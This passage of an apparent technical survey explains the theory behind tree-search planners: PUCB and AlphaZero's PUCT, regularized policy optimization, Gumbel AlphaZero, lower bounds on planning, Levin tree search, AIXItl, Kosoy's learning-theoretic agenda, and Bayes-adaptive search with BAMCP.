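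The comparison also put UCT at a disadvantage. In line with the theory, Feldman and Domshlak set its exploration constant to the full range of possible returns, which is 120 at the root of the 5 × 5 grid. If UCT had divided 150,000 simulations equally among eight moves, each move's bonus would still have been about 3, while the average losses on that grid were below 1. With this setting, UCT can hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. When UCT did well on sailing in the original experiments, it had state-value estimates accurate to within 10 percent.

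Domshlak and Feldman report that, with little time, UCT sometimes found a reasonable action before BRUE did. They therefore tested a variant of BRUE that expands its tree more selectively. With about five seconds per decision, the variant had the best overall score on each of five problems from a 2011 planning competition. Averaging random simulations, with no tree below the root, scored about as well as UCT.

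Domshlak and Feldman also found that, among the programs that had made UCT popular, the successful ones all combined it with other sources of guidance. The Go program MoGo, for example, used RAVE, which quickly estimates a move's value by sharing results between related positions. With RAVE, MoGo played best when its programmers set the UCB1 bonus to zero.

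## A predictor that guides the search: what is proved for PUCB and not for PUCT

UCB1 has to pull every arm once before it can compare them. On a full-sized Go board, with up to 362 possible actions, this alone can use up a small search budget. *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (Rosin, 2009) proves a guarantee for PUCB, an algorithm that uses a predictor to recommend some of the arms before the first pull. AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, is based on this work, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

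### Rosin's bandit with a predictor

The predictor gives each arm i a positive weight M_i, and the weights sum to 1. On trial t, Rosin's algorithm PUCB ("predictor + UCB") pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(3 ln t / 2s) − (2/M_i) × √(ln t / t)

where s is the number of earlier pulls of that arm. For an arm with no pulls yet, the rule sets the average to 1, the highest possible payoff, and leaves out the middle term. The middle term is nearly the same as UCB1's bonus. The last term is a penalty on arms with a low weight. At trial 100 it is 0.86 for an arm with a weight of 0.5 and 43 for an arm with a weight of 0.01. The penalty shrinks over time, so the observed payoffs eventually outweigh the prediction.

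For payoffs between 0 and 1 and any n above 1, Rosin proves that the expected cumulative regret after n trials is at most

(17/M*) × √(n ln n)

where M* is the weight on the best arm. The number of arms K does not appear. UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(Kn ln n), so PUCB has the better rate when M* is well above 1/√K. With 400 arms that means a weight above 0.05, or twenty times an equal share. If the predictor knows nothing and gives every arm 1/K, the bound is worse than UCB1's by a factor of √K. Rosin shows that giving every arm a weight of 1/√K instead, so that the weights no longer sum to 1, restores UCB1's rate.

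The constant 17 is large. Regret can never exceed n, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 2,200 trials even if M* is close to 1, and for about the first 370,000 if M* is 0.1. Rosin says the constant is not tight.

The theorem also suggests how to choose the weights. Suppose the predictor gives the correct probability P_i that each arm i is the best. The average of 1/M* is then the sum of P_i/M_i, which is smallest when M_i is proportional to the square root of P_i. Take one arm with a probability of 0.9 and a hundred arms with 0.001 each. Using the probabilities themselves as weights, as AlphaZero does with its network's probabilities, gives an average of 101, while using their square roots gives about 17.

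### How the proof works

The first step limits how many arms PUCB tries. An arm with a weight below M*/(1.61√n) has such a large penalty that the best arm always has a higher index. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 1.61√n/M* arms can reach this threshold, and the first pull of each adds at most 1 to the regret.

As in the proof for UCB1, any later pull of a worse arm requires either a sample average unusually far from its true mean or a bonus large enough to close the gap between the arms, which here includes the difference in penalties. The first case accounts for fewer than 3.3 expected pulls per arm.

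The remaining pulls are due to a large bonus. At most 2/M* arms can have more than half the best arm's weight, and together they add at most 11√(n ln n)/M* to the regret. An arm with less weight has a higher penalty, which in effect adds to its gap and limits its regret to 3M_i√(n ln n). Because the weights sum to 1, the regret from all such arms is at most 3√(n ln n). Neither total depends on the number of arms K, so K does not appear in the bound.

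The proof for PUCB covers a single bandit with independent payoffs, so it does not apply inside a search tree, for the same reasons that UCB1's proof does not. Rosin had Go in mind but left open whether PUCB could be adapted for a full Go program.

### What AlphaZero changed

At each node, AlphaZero adds the PUCT bonus, already met on the D-chain, to an action's estimated value Q(a), and chooses the action with the highest total:

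Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here π(a) is the action's prior probability, n(a) its number of visits, N the total visits to all actions at the node, and c the constant c_puct.

| | PUCB | PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the prediction | Subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/M_i | Multiplies the bonus by π(a) |
| Bonus as the action's own visits grow | Falls as 1/√s | Falls as 1/(1 + n(a)) |
| Bonus as total visits grow | Rises as √(ln t) | Rises as √N |
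| Starting estimate of an untried action | 1, the maximum | Often 0 or the lowest value in the tree |
| Payoffs | Independent, with a fixed mean | Change as the tree below grows |
| Aim | Low cumulative regret | A good final action and a training target |

Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that AlphaZero's developers described PUCT as a variant of PUCB but that "a complete proof was never presented". Researchers generally assume that the developers found the formula by experiment.

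Rosin's proof for PUCB does not extend to PUCT, even for a single bandit with independent payoffs. PUCB's bonus is large enough that the probability of an arm's average plus its bonus falling below the true mean shrinks as t⁻³. Under PUCT, an action with a prior of ½ and half of the N visits has a bonus of about c/√N, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the same probability only to exp(−c²). For c = 1.25, this bound is 21 percent, however large N becomes.

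Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give an example with two slot machines and equal priors. Under PUCT, the share of pulls that go to the worse machine falls only as 1/√N, where N is the total number of pulls, so the number of wrong pulls grows as √N, compared with ln N for UCB1. The repaired analysis of UCT by Shah and colleagues does not cover PUCT, because it uses a different bonus and has no prior.

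### The cost of a low prior

Suppose the search has given nearly all its visits to one action, and the starting estimate of an untried action is lower by Δ. The favourite's own bonus is then close to zero, while the untried action's bonus is cπ√N. The search first tries it when this bonus reaches Δ, which happens at about

N = (Δ / (cπ))²

For Δ = 0.5, c = 1.25 and a prior of 0.001, that is 160,000 visits. The value of c comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. MuZero rescales all values to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest found in the tree so far, so a Δ of 0.5 is half of that range. In MuZero, c also grows slowly with N, as 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653)/19,652), which reduces the number of visits before the first visit to about 43,000.

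These are visits to the node where the choice arises, and a node several moves below the root receives only a fraction of all simulations. After 800 visits with c fixed at 1.25, the search has not tried any action that trails by 0.5 and has a prior below 1.4 percent. If the prior is exactly zero, the action never gets a bonus and the search may never try it, so PUCT is not consistent without some condition on the prior. When several hard choices follow one another, the delays can compound, as in the double-exponential bound that Orseau and Munos proved for the D-chain.

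PUCB would take even longer in the same situation. If the favourite averages 0.5 with a weight of 0.999 and the untried arm has a weight of 0.001, PUCB doesn't pull the untried arm until about trial 310 million. The untried arm's starting estimate of 1 is higher than the favourite's average, but its penalty delays the first pull. PUCB's theorem accounts for this delay with the factor 1/M*, which is 1,000 if the untried arm is the best. Nobody has a theorem for PUCT that quantifies the effect of a poor prior in a whole tree.

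### Visit counts as a compromise between value and prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a different way to explain PUCT. They showed that its visit counts approximately follow the policy y that maximizes

Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ_N × KL(π, y)

The first term is the policy's average estimated value. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/y(a)), which is zero only when the two policies are equal. The weight on the penalty is

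λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of actions. It rises until N equals |A| and then falls, roughly as c/√N, so a larger budget lets the search move further from the prior.

The link follows from rewriting the bonus. Let the visit share of an action be (1 + n(a))/(|A| + N), which counts one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. PUCT's index is then exactly

Q(a) + λ_N × π(a) / (visit share of a)

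This is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a), evaluated at the current visit shares. PUCT therefore gives the next visit to the action whose share is most worth increasing. At the optimum, all these derivatives must equal the same number α, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would raise the objective. Solving for y gives

y(a) = λ_N π(a) / (α − Q(a))

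with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. An action with less than its optimal share has an index above α, and an action with more than its optimal share has an index below α. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so some action is always at or below its optimal share. PUCT never chooses an action that is above it, and each visit pulls the counts towards the optimum.

In this example, two actions have fixed values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the prior gives the better one a probability of only 0.2. With c = 1.25, the optimal policy changes with the budget as follows.

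| Visits N | λ_N | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 33% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 90% |

At 50 visits the prior still outweighs the difference in value, and the most visited action is the worse one.

If the optimal policy stayed constant during the search, the visit shares would differ from it by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). In a real search it changes, because λ_N changes with every visit and the values change as the tree grows. The result applies to a single node and treats the Q values in the objective as given. It is not a regret bound, because those values are estimates and the result does not limit their error. On the D-chain, PUCT can follow the objective closely and still keep taking the first exit, because the estimated value of moving on is wrong.

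Grill, Altché and colleagues also argued for using the optimal policy in place of the visit counts. When the search finds a good line, the optimal policy changes at once, while the counts need many more visits to reflect it. They tested this in a scaled-down MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, the new version clearly outperformed the original, and most of the gain came from using the optimal policy to train the network. From about 24 simulations, the two were comparable.

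### Gumbel AlphaZero

AlphaZero trains its policy network to imitate the search, so the network improves only if the search plays better than the network alone. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example where the search plays worse. Three actions A, B and C have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network earns 0.2 on average. A planner with two simulations that examines the two most probable actions and takes the better one earns 0. PUCT also earns 0 with two simulations if untried actions start with a value of 0, because it tries A, then B, then A again, and reaches C only on the fourth simulation.

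AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that the search sometimes visits unlikely actions. But the noise can make a good prior worse, so it does not guarantee an improvement.

Danihelka and colleagues replace this with a different kind of randomness. For each action, their planner draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to ln π(a). The action with the highest total is then exactly a random draw from the prior, and the n actions with the highest totals are n draws without replacement. The planner evaluates those n actions and returns the one with the highest value of

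g(a) + ln π(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is any increasing function.

To prove that this improves on the prior, fix the random numbers and let S be the action with the highest total before the values are added. S is the action that sampling from the prior would have chosen, and it is always among the n candidates. Because S starts with the highest total, the planner can choose another candidate only if that candidate has a higher value. The returned action is therefore never worse than S, and averaging over the random numbers gives an expected value at least as high as the prior's. In the example, two draws include C about 49 percent of the time, so the planner earns about 0.49 if σ gives enough weight to value, compared with 0.2 for the network.

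The guarantee requires correct action values. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, the prior gives the better one a probability of 0.9, and the value estimates are swapped. With a strong σ, the planner almost always picks the worse action, and the expected value falls from the prior's 0.9 to nearly 0. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a policy that scores better on the search's own estimates need not have a higher true value. It also notes that evaluating the same position again with a deterministic network repeats the same error, whereas fresh random rollouts would average out some of their error. Even with correct values, the theorem only compares the planner with its prior and does not bound how much worse the planner is than the best action.

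When evaluations are noisy, Danihelka and colleagues use a bandit algorithm called Sequential Halving at the root, because it is designed for low simple regret. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations. Each round divides its simulations equally among the remaining candidates and then drops the worse half, so each remaining candidate gets about 3 visits in the first round, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and 25 in the fourth.

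They also change the training target to include actions the search never tried. Each untried action receives the average value of the current policy, and the new target raises the probability of actions with higher values. If the search in the example tries only A and B and finds both worth 0, C gets a value of 0.2 and its probability rises, although the search never evaluated it. This change also provably improves the policy if the values are exact. In practice, the program must estimate the policy's average value from its value network and the actions it has visited.

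The difference is largest at small budgets. On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. In large runs with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded MuZero on full-sized Go and AlphaZero on chess.

### Deriving new rules with priors

Grill, Altché and colleagues started from PUCT and identified the objective it approximately optimizes. Weichart's method, Inverse-RPO (for "regularized policy optimization"), reverses this procedure to add a prior to a bandit rule that lacks one, such as UCB1.

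1. Write the bonus as a common factor times a function h of the action's visit share. For UCB1, h(x) is 1/√x.
2. Find a convex function f whose derivative is −h. Here f(x) = 2(1 − √x). The sum of f over all actions is the penalty in an objective that has no prior yet.
3. Bring in the prior by replacing f(y(a)) with π(a) × f(y(a)/π(a)). The penalty now measures the distance from the prior.
4. Take the derivative again to recover a selection rule. UCB1's bonus becomes c√(π(a) ln N / (1 + n(a))).

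Grill, Altché and colleagues had already proposed this last rule, which Weichart calls UCT-P. Weichart's new rules come from UCB-V, a bandit algorithm that explores an arm less when its payoffs vary little. One of them, PUCT-V, multiplies PUCT's √N/(1 + n(a)) by the observed standard deviation of the action's payoffs and adds a smaller term that does not depend on the deviation. In tests on simplified Atari games with 64 simulations per move, PUCT-V did better than PUCT on the two games with random events and about as well on the deterministic ones.

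The derivation determines where the prior belongs in the formula, but it provides no regret bound for the new rule. UCT-P can be much more sensitive to a poor prior than PUCT because the logarithm in its exploration term grows so slowly. An untried action with a prior of 0.001 that trails by 0.5 gets its first visit when c√(π ln N) reaches 0.5. With c = 1.25, ln N must reach 160, which takes about 10⁶⁹ visits, compared with 160,000 for PUCT.

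### Current uses

Some of the most prominent uses of this kind of search are in programs that prove mathematical theorems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof selects proof steps with a formula similar to PUCT, guided by the probabilities from its policy network. *Aristotle* (2025) and *NanoProof* (2026) describe other provers with searches adapted from AlphaZero. The lack of a finite-budget guarantee matters less for these provers than it would for a robot, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step, so a poor search can miss a proof but can't lead to a false one being accepted. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes leading provers that, instead of using tree search, write whole proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages.

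Other groups use PUCT to search for computer programs. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), each node is a complete program, and a language model writes a new version of the program with the highest PUCT score in the whole tree. The system ranks programs by their task scores so that one exploration constant, c = 1, works across different tasks. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a similar search to find models of a simulated zebrafish brain, but gives every program the same prior. Rosin changed UCB1 to use an informed predictor, which a flat prior does not provide.

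Frankston and Howard apply the optimal policy of Grill, Altché and colleagues throughout the tree. Their search, RMCTS, divides its simulations among the actions in proportion to the prior, without waiting for earlier results, so the network can evaluate many positions at once. With 2,048 simulations from a single Othello position, RMCTS took 14 milliseconds, compared with 790 for the usual search. An action with a prior of 0.001 gets on average one visit per thousand simulations at its node, however low its starting estimate. But the search cannot shift simulations towards an action that turns out to be good. Even so, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the training time on the three board games tested.

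## What an ideal planner's guarantee costs, and which assumptions lower the price

The table compares the main budgets worked out so far. The first four rows are for a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and two actions per state. In the OPD row, κ is the branching factor of the near-optimal part of the tree.

| Planner | Problem | Budget | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse sampling | Any | about 10¹³³⁷ calls | Enough |
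| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Any | about 10³⁰⁰ calls | Enough |
| Any planner with only a generative model | Hidden rewarded leaf | about 4 million calls | Required |
| OPD | No randomness | 650 expansions (κ = 1.1) to 18 trillion (κ = 2) | Enough |
| PUCT, no value network | 32-step chain | over 10¹⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰ simulations | Required |
| UCT | 32-step chain | at least 14 nested exponentials | Required |

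Better algorithms could lower most of these numbers, but none can go below the bound in the third row on every problem, and that bound rises steeply with the discount factor. To do better on every problem, a planner needs more information or an easier goal.

### Reading the rules instead of querying a simulator

A planner that could read its simulator's code, instead of only querying the simulator, might find the hidden reward at once. Complexity theorists study this case with compactly described MDPs, in which a state is a list of yes-or-no variables and short rules give the effect of each action. Fifty variables give about 10¹⁵ states, although the rules may fit on a page.

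Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete for such compact descriptions. Every problem solvable in exponential time can therefore be converted, in polynomial time, into a planning problem of this kind. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can plan in polynomial time for every compact description. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

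If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. This version is closer to the problem of a planner that looks only as far as its effective horizon. Both results concern the worst case, and many individual descriptions are easy.

### When the action values are linear

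A planner might do better if it knew something about the action values. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, studied a strong form of such knowledge. The problem lasts H steps, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner has a generative model. For each step h, state s and action a, the planner also has a list φ_h(s, a) of d numbers, called features. It knows that some fixed list θ of d numbers gives every optimal action value exactly:

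Q_h(s, a) = φ_h(s, a) · θ

The only unknown is θ, which has d entries no matter how many states there are. The planner cannot solve for θ directly, though, because the simulator returns rewards, not optimal action values.

Weisz and colleagues proved that, even with this knowledge, any planner whose policy is always within 9/128 of the optimum needs, on the hardest problem, an expected number of calls exponential in the smaller of d and H. For discounted problems, the number is exponential in d.

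In their hard problem, every state offers the same large set of actions, and the same action is best in every state. Taking that action gives a reward and ends the game, while any other new action leads one level deeper. At the first step, the best action is better than the rest by at least 1/4. The features of different actions are almost at right angles to each other, so testing one action reveals very little about the others. The planner can test actions one by one, or it can try to infer the best action from the random rewards at the last step, but those rewards carry so little information that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with H.

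The proof gives a strong result only when the number of features is very large. The version with a bound of order 2^H uses about e^((d−1)/128) actions, or roughly 2,450 for 1,000 features and 10³⁴ for 10,000. Planning is also easier over short horizons. Weisz and colleagues show that a standard method, least-squares value iteration, comes within δ of the optimum using about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² calls, regardless of the number of states or actions. For 10 features, 5 steps and δ = 0.1, that is about 300 billion calls, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

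Stronger assumptions make a polynomial number of calls sufficient. Weisz and colleagues list several that researchers already knew:

- The action values of every policy are linear in the features, not only those of the optimal policy.
- All rewards and transitions are deterministic. One method then makes at most d suboptimal choices over any number of episodes.
- The features of every state and action are weighted averages of those at a small set of states and actions.

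In 2021, Weisz and other colleagues introduced TensorPlan, an algorithm that needs polynomially many calls if the optimal state values are linear and the number of actions is fixed. The exponent grows with the number of actions, and a 2022 follow-up showed that some such growth is unavoidable.

An algorithm that makes few calls may still need a lot of computation. Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem with linear optimal values, even with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of actions, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

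### Rewarding the planner for acting randomly

Changing the objective can also make planning easier. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The value of a state then becomes

V(s) = λ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

With K actions, this is at most λ ln K above the largest action value.

Grill and colleagues designed SmoothCruiser for this objective. The regularized value is a smooth function of the action values, whereas the ordinary maximum has a sharp corner where two actions tie. A linear approximation around a rough estimate of the action values therefore has an error of at most the square of the estimate's error, divided by λ.

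To estimate a state's value to within ε, SmoothCruiser first estimates the action values to within about √ε, which takes about 1/ε samples per action instead of 1/ε². It then draws one action at random, with probabilities based on the rough estimates, and samples its value to correct the result. The rough estimates themselves need values that are accurate only to about √ε, so the next round takes about 1/√ε samples, and so on. The sample counts multiply to

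1/ε × 1/ε^(1/2) × 1/ε^(1/4) × … ≤ 1/ε²

SmoothCruiser needs about 1/ε² such values at the root, so it makes about 1/ε⁴ calls in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any number of states, and its exponent stays at 4 as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It does not contradict the hidden-leaf bound, whose exponent is about 69 at γ = 0.99, because that bound applies to the ordinary objective and SmoothCruiser estimates a different quantity.

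SmoothCruiser does not solve the original, unregularized problem efficiently. The regularized value can differ from the unregularized one by up to λ ln K/(1 − γ). To keep this difference below 0.1 with two actions and γ = 0.9, λ can be at most 0.0144. But SmoothCruiser uses its straight-line approximation only for tolerances below (1 − √γ)λ/K, which is 0.00037 here. Above that threshold it samples uniformly, like sparse sampling. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, its formulas give more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ calls. A smaller tolerance does not help, because λ must shrink with it, which also lowers the threshold.

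If λ stays at 1, the 1/ε⁴ rate applies to tolerances below about 0.026, but its constant factor still exceeds 10¹⁵⁰⁰ because it includes the uniform sampling needed to reach that threshold. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical in most situations.

*Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (Dam, 2026) lowers the exponent of 1/ε from 4 to 3 by replacing the straight line with a quadratic curve. If the approximation's error scales as the estimate's error to the power β, the number of calls is about (1/ε)^(2 + 2/(β − 1)), where β is 2 for a straight line and 3 for the quadratic curve. The new bound requires a fixed amount of regularization, and its constants grow as the regularization weakens.

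### A policy that makes the solution likely

Levin tree search, discussed earlier for the D-chain, instead relies on a policy that gives a reasonable probability to the actions on a solution path. Orseau and colleagues proved that the number of nodes it expands is at most the goal's depth (counting the root as 1) divided by the policy's probability of the path to the goal.

Suppose a puzzle has four actions per state and a solution of 40 moves. A policy that gives every correct move a probability of 0.9 gives the whole path a probability of about 0.0148, so the bound is 41/0.0148, or about 2,800 expansions. If the policy instead gives three of the correct moves a probability of 0.05, the bound rises to about 16 million, because each of these low probabilities multiplies it by 18. With a uniform policy, the bound is about 5 × 10²⁵.

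Let c be this ratio at the goal. The search expands nodes in increasing order of the ratio, so every node expanded before the goal has a ratio of at most c, which means its depth is at most c times its probability. Call an expanded node an end node if it has no expanded children. Every expanded node lies on a path to an end node, so the number of expansions is at most the sum of the end nodes' depths. The end nodes' probabilities add up to at most 1, so this sum is at most c.

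Dividing by the probability alone would not work. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, one branch is an endless chain of nodes that each have probability ½. A search that always expands the most probable node follows this chain forever and never reaches a goal with probability ¼ in another branch.

The bound uses only one path, which is wasteful when there are many solutions. If 1,000 solutions at depth 40 each have a probability of one in a million, the bound is 40 million expansions. Sampling paths of that length from the policy would find a solution after about 40,000 expansions on average. LubyTS, a second algorithm by Orseau and colleagues, does not require the depth in advance, and its bound in this case is about 860,000 expansions.

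*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound close to the original guarantee, differing by a factor of an average depth times one less than the number of actions. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) describes another successor, which adds an estimate of the remaining distance to the depth. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to language models, treating reasoning steps as actions.

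The guarantee covers only one aspect of the solution's quality, the ratio of its depth to its probability. A user cannot calculate the bound in advance, because it depends on a path that the search has not yet found.

Robot navigation has another useful kind of structure, since nearby positions are usually similar. Schramm and Boularias (2024), in *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, reward a search for covering the space of states evenly. Their planner, Volume-MCTS, is more likely to expand a node that has a high estimated value or a large unexplored region around it. They prove bounds on how efficiently it explores when transitions are deterministic and the space is bounded.

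### Time-bounded AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal planner that assumes almost nothing about its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate its choices exactly.

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t per decision. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each step, it runs those within the length limit. Each proposes an action and estimates the reward it will achieve, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

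Each step takes on the order of t × 2^l operations, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of operations each program may run. If programs are limited to 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and a million operations, a single decision takes about 10³⁶ operations, or 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Each extra bit doubles that time. The initial search for proofs also takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. Practical approximations such as MC-AIXI consider far fewer models and search them by sampling.

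### What the learning-theoretic agenda asks for

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads a research programme to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, so that researchers can prove whether an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists limited computation as its first problem. Simply limiting the resources of AIXI's programs typically produces agents that are computable but still intractable.

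Kosoy asks for a prior over hypotheses about the world that favours simple ones but is rich enough to describe reality. Finding a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis should be feasible, for example in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis's description and the agent's history. An agent that does not know which hypothesis is true should also be able to learn in polynomial time with low regret, at least when no action is irreversible.

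Given Littman's results, a language that could describe every compact MDP would almost certainly fail the polynomial-time requirement. Learning is already feasible for MDPs with few states, but Kosoy considers these models too simple for the real world. They also usually do not favour simple hypotheses, and they exclude irreversible actions. When actions can be irreversible, even approximating the best policy under uncertainty is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

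One of Kosoy's candidates for a better language builds large MDPs from parts that run independently or on different timescales. A program can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the MDP's description. In 2023, regret bounds for learning in this language were still future work.

Most of the published results concern a simpler setting called robust bandits, where each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary chooses among them. Regret is measured against the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for this setting, and Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended them to a broader class of problems. Neither paper showed that a learner could achieve these bounds with a feasible amount of computation.

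*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for a special case of robust bandits. Arms and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome with linear equations that satisfy a technical condition. The learner's regret after T rounds is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a better rate.

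Kosoy and Pathak require an efficient learner's regret to be at most a polynomial in the problem's size times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T, an exponential-time learner could qualify as efficient by playing arbitrarily until its history was so long that its computation counted as polynomial.

A small change to the special case can make the problem NP-hard, either letting the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, or letting the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

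These results are still far from the agenda's goals. A bandit problem has no sequence of states to plan through, and the special case does not include a prior that favours simple hypotheses. A main focus of Kosoy's undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is a theory of how learners could exploit the way the world is built from parts, with the aim of exponentially reducing the data and computation they need.

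## Searching over beliefs: approximating Bayes-optimal exploration

Most of the planners discussed so far have an accurate simulator of their environment. A robot in an unfamiliar building has none, so it must decide how much reward to give up now to learn what its actions do. The planner AIXI makes this decision ideally but is uncomputable. Tree search can approximate the ideal decision for narrower classes of environments.

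### Making knowledge part of the state

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be facing. After each transition, it updates this distribution by Bayes' rule to get its posterior.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) adds this knowledge to the state. Each of its states, called a hyperstate, pairs an ordinary state s with the history h of everything the planner has done and seen. The probability of moving from s to s′ is an average over all the MDPs M that are still possible, weighted by the posterior:

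P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_M P(M | h) × P_M(s′ | s, a)

The planner knows its own prior, so it knows every term in this formula. The BAMDP is therefore an ordinary planning problem, though a far larger one, and its optimal policy, called Bayes-optimal, has the highest expected reward possible under the prior. This policy explores exactly when the better choices that become possible later are worth more than the reward it gives up by exploring, so the planner needs no separate rule for exploration. *Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) points out that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the length of the history. Two slot machines that pay 0 or 1 have about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 pulls. If the planner's beliefs about the two machines are independent, only the numbers of wins and losses on each machine matter, which reduces this to 1,771 cases, but a problem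 with many states has a separate count for every possible transition.

### An experiment that pays off after five steps

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A new arm either gives 1 on every pull, with probability 0.2, or always gives 0, so a single pull reveals which type it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

Trying the new arm costs 0.3 in expected immediate reward. Afterwards the planner can use whichever arm is better, which is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 per step, or 0.1 more than the safe arm. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, the advantage of trying the new arm is

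−0.3 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(H−1))

| Steps considered | Safe arm throughout | New arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.740 |
| 4 | 1.720 | 1.663 |
| 5 | 2.048 | 2.057 |
| No limit | 5.000 | 5.600 |

A planner that looks at most four steps ahead chooses the safe arm. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same calculation at the next step and never tries the new arm. If the new arm is good, the planner earns half of what it could. If the probability that the new arm is good is 0.1 instead of 0.2, trying it is still worthwhile, but only a planner that looks at least 22 steps ahead will do so.

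### BAMCP

UCT can search a BAMDP like any other MDP, but it is slow because the program must update the beliefs by Bayes' rule after every simulated transition before it can draw the next state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduces BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), which avoids these updates. The program draws one MDP from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and discards it at the end. In between, it runs ordinary UCT, drawing every next state from the sampled MDP and storing a separate average for each history.

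The program updates its posterior only after a real action. Drawing a model once per simulation is called root sampling. The planner's beliefs should differ deeper in the tree, and root sampling achieves this without further updates because the simulated outcomes determine which nodes each simulation reaches. Suppose the new arm is good with probability 0.2, and that a good arm now pays 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent. Of 1,000 simulations that try the arm, about 200 use a model in which it is good, and about 180 of these receive a payment. About 80 of the 800 with a bad arm also receive one. The node for "tried the arm and was paid" therefore gets about 260 simulations, and the arm is good in 69 percent of them, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule.

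In general, the share of simulations in which a given model reaches a node is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability of the observations on the way there, and this product determines the posterior. This holds only if the choice of actions in the tree depends on the history and not on the sampled model. If the choice could depend on the model, the program would pull the new arm mainly in simulations where the arm was good, and the resulting average would be too high. The match with Bayes' rule also holds only in distribution, since a node visited once reflects a single sampled model.

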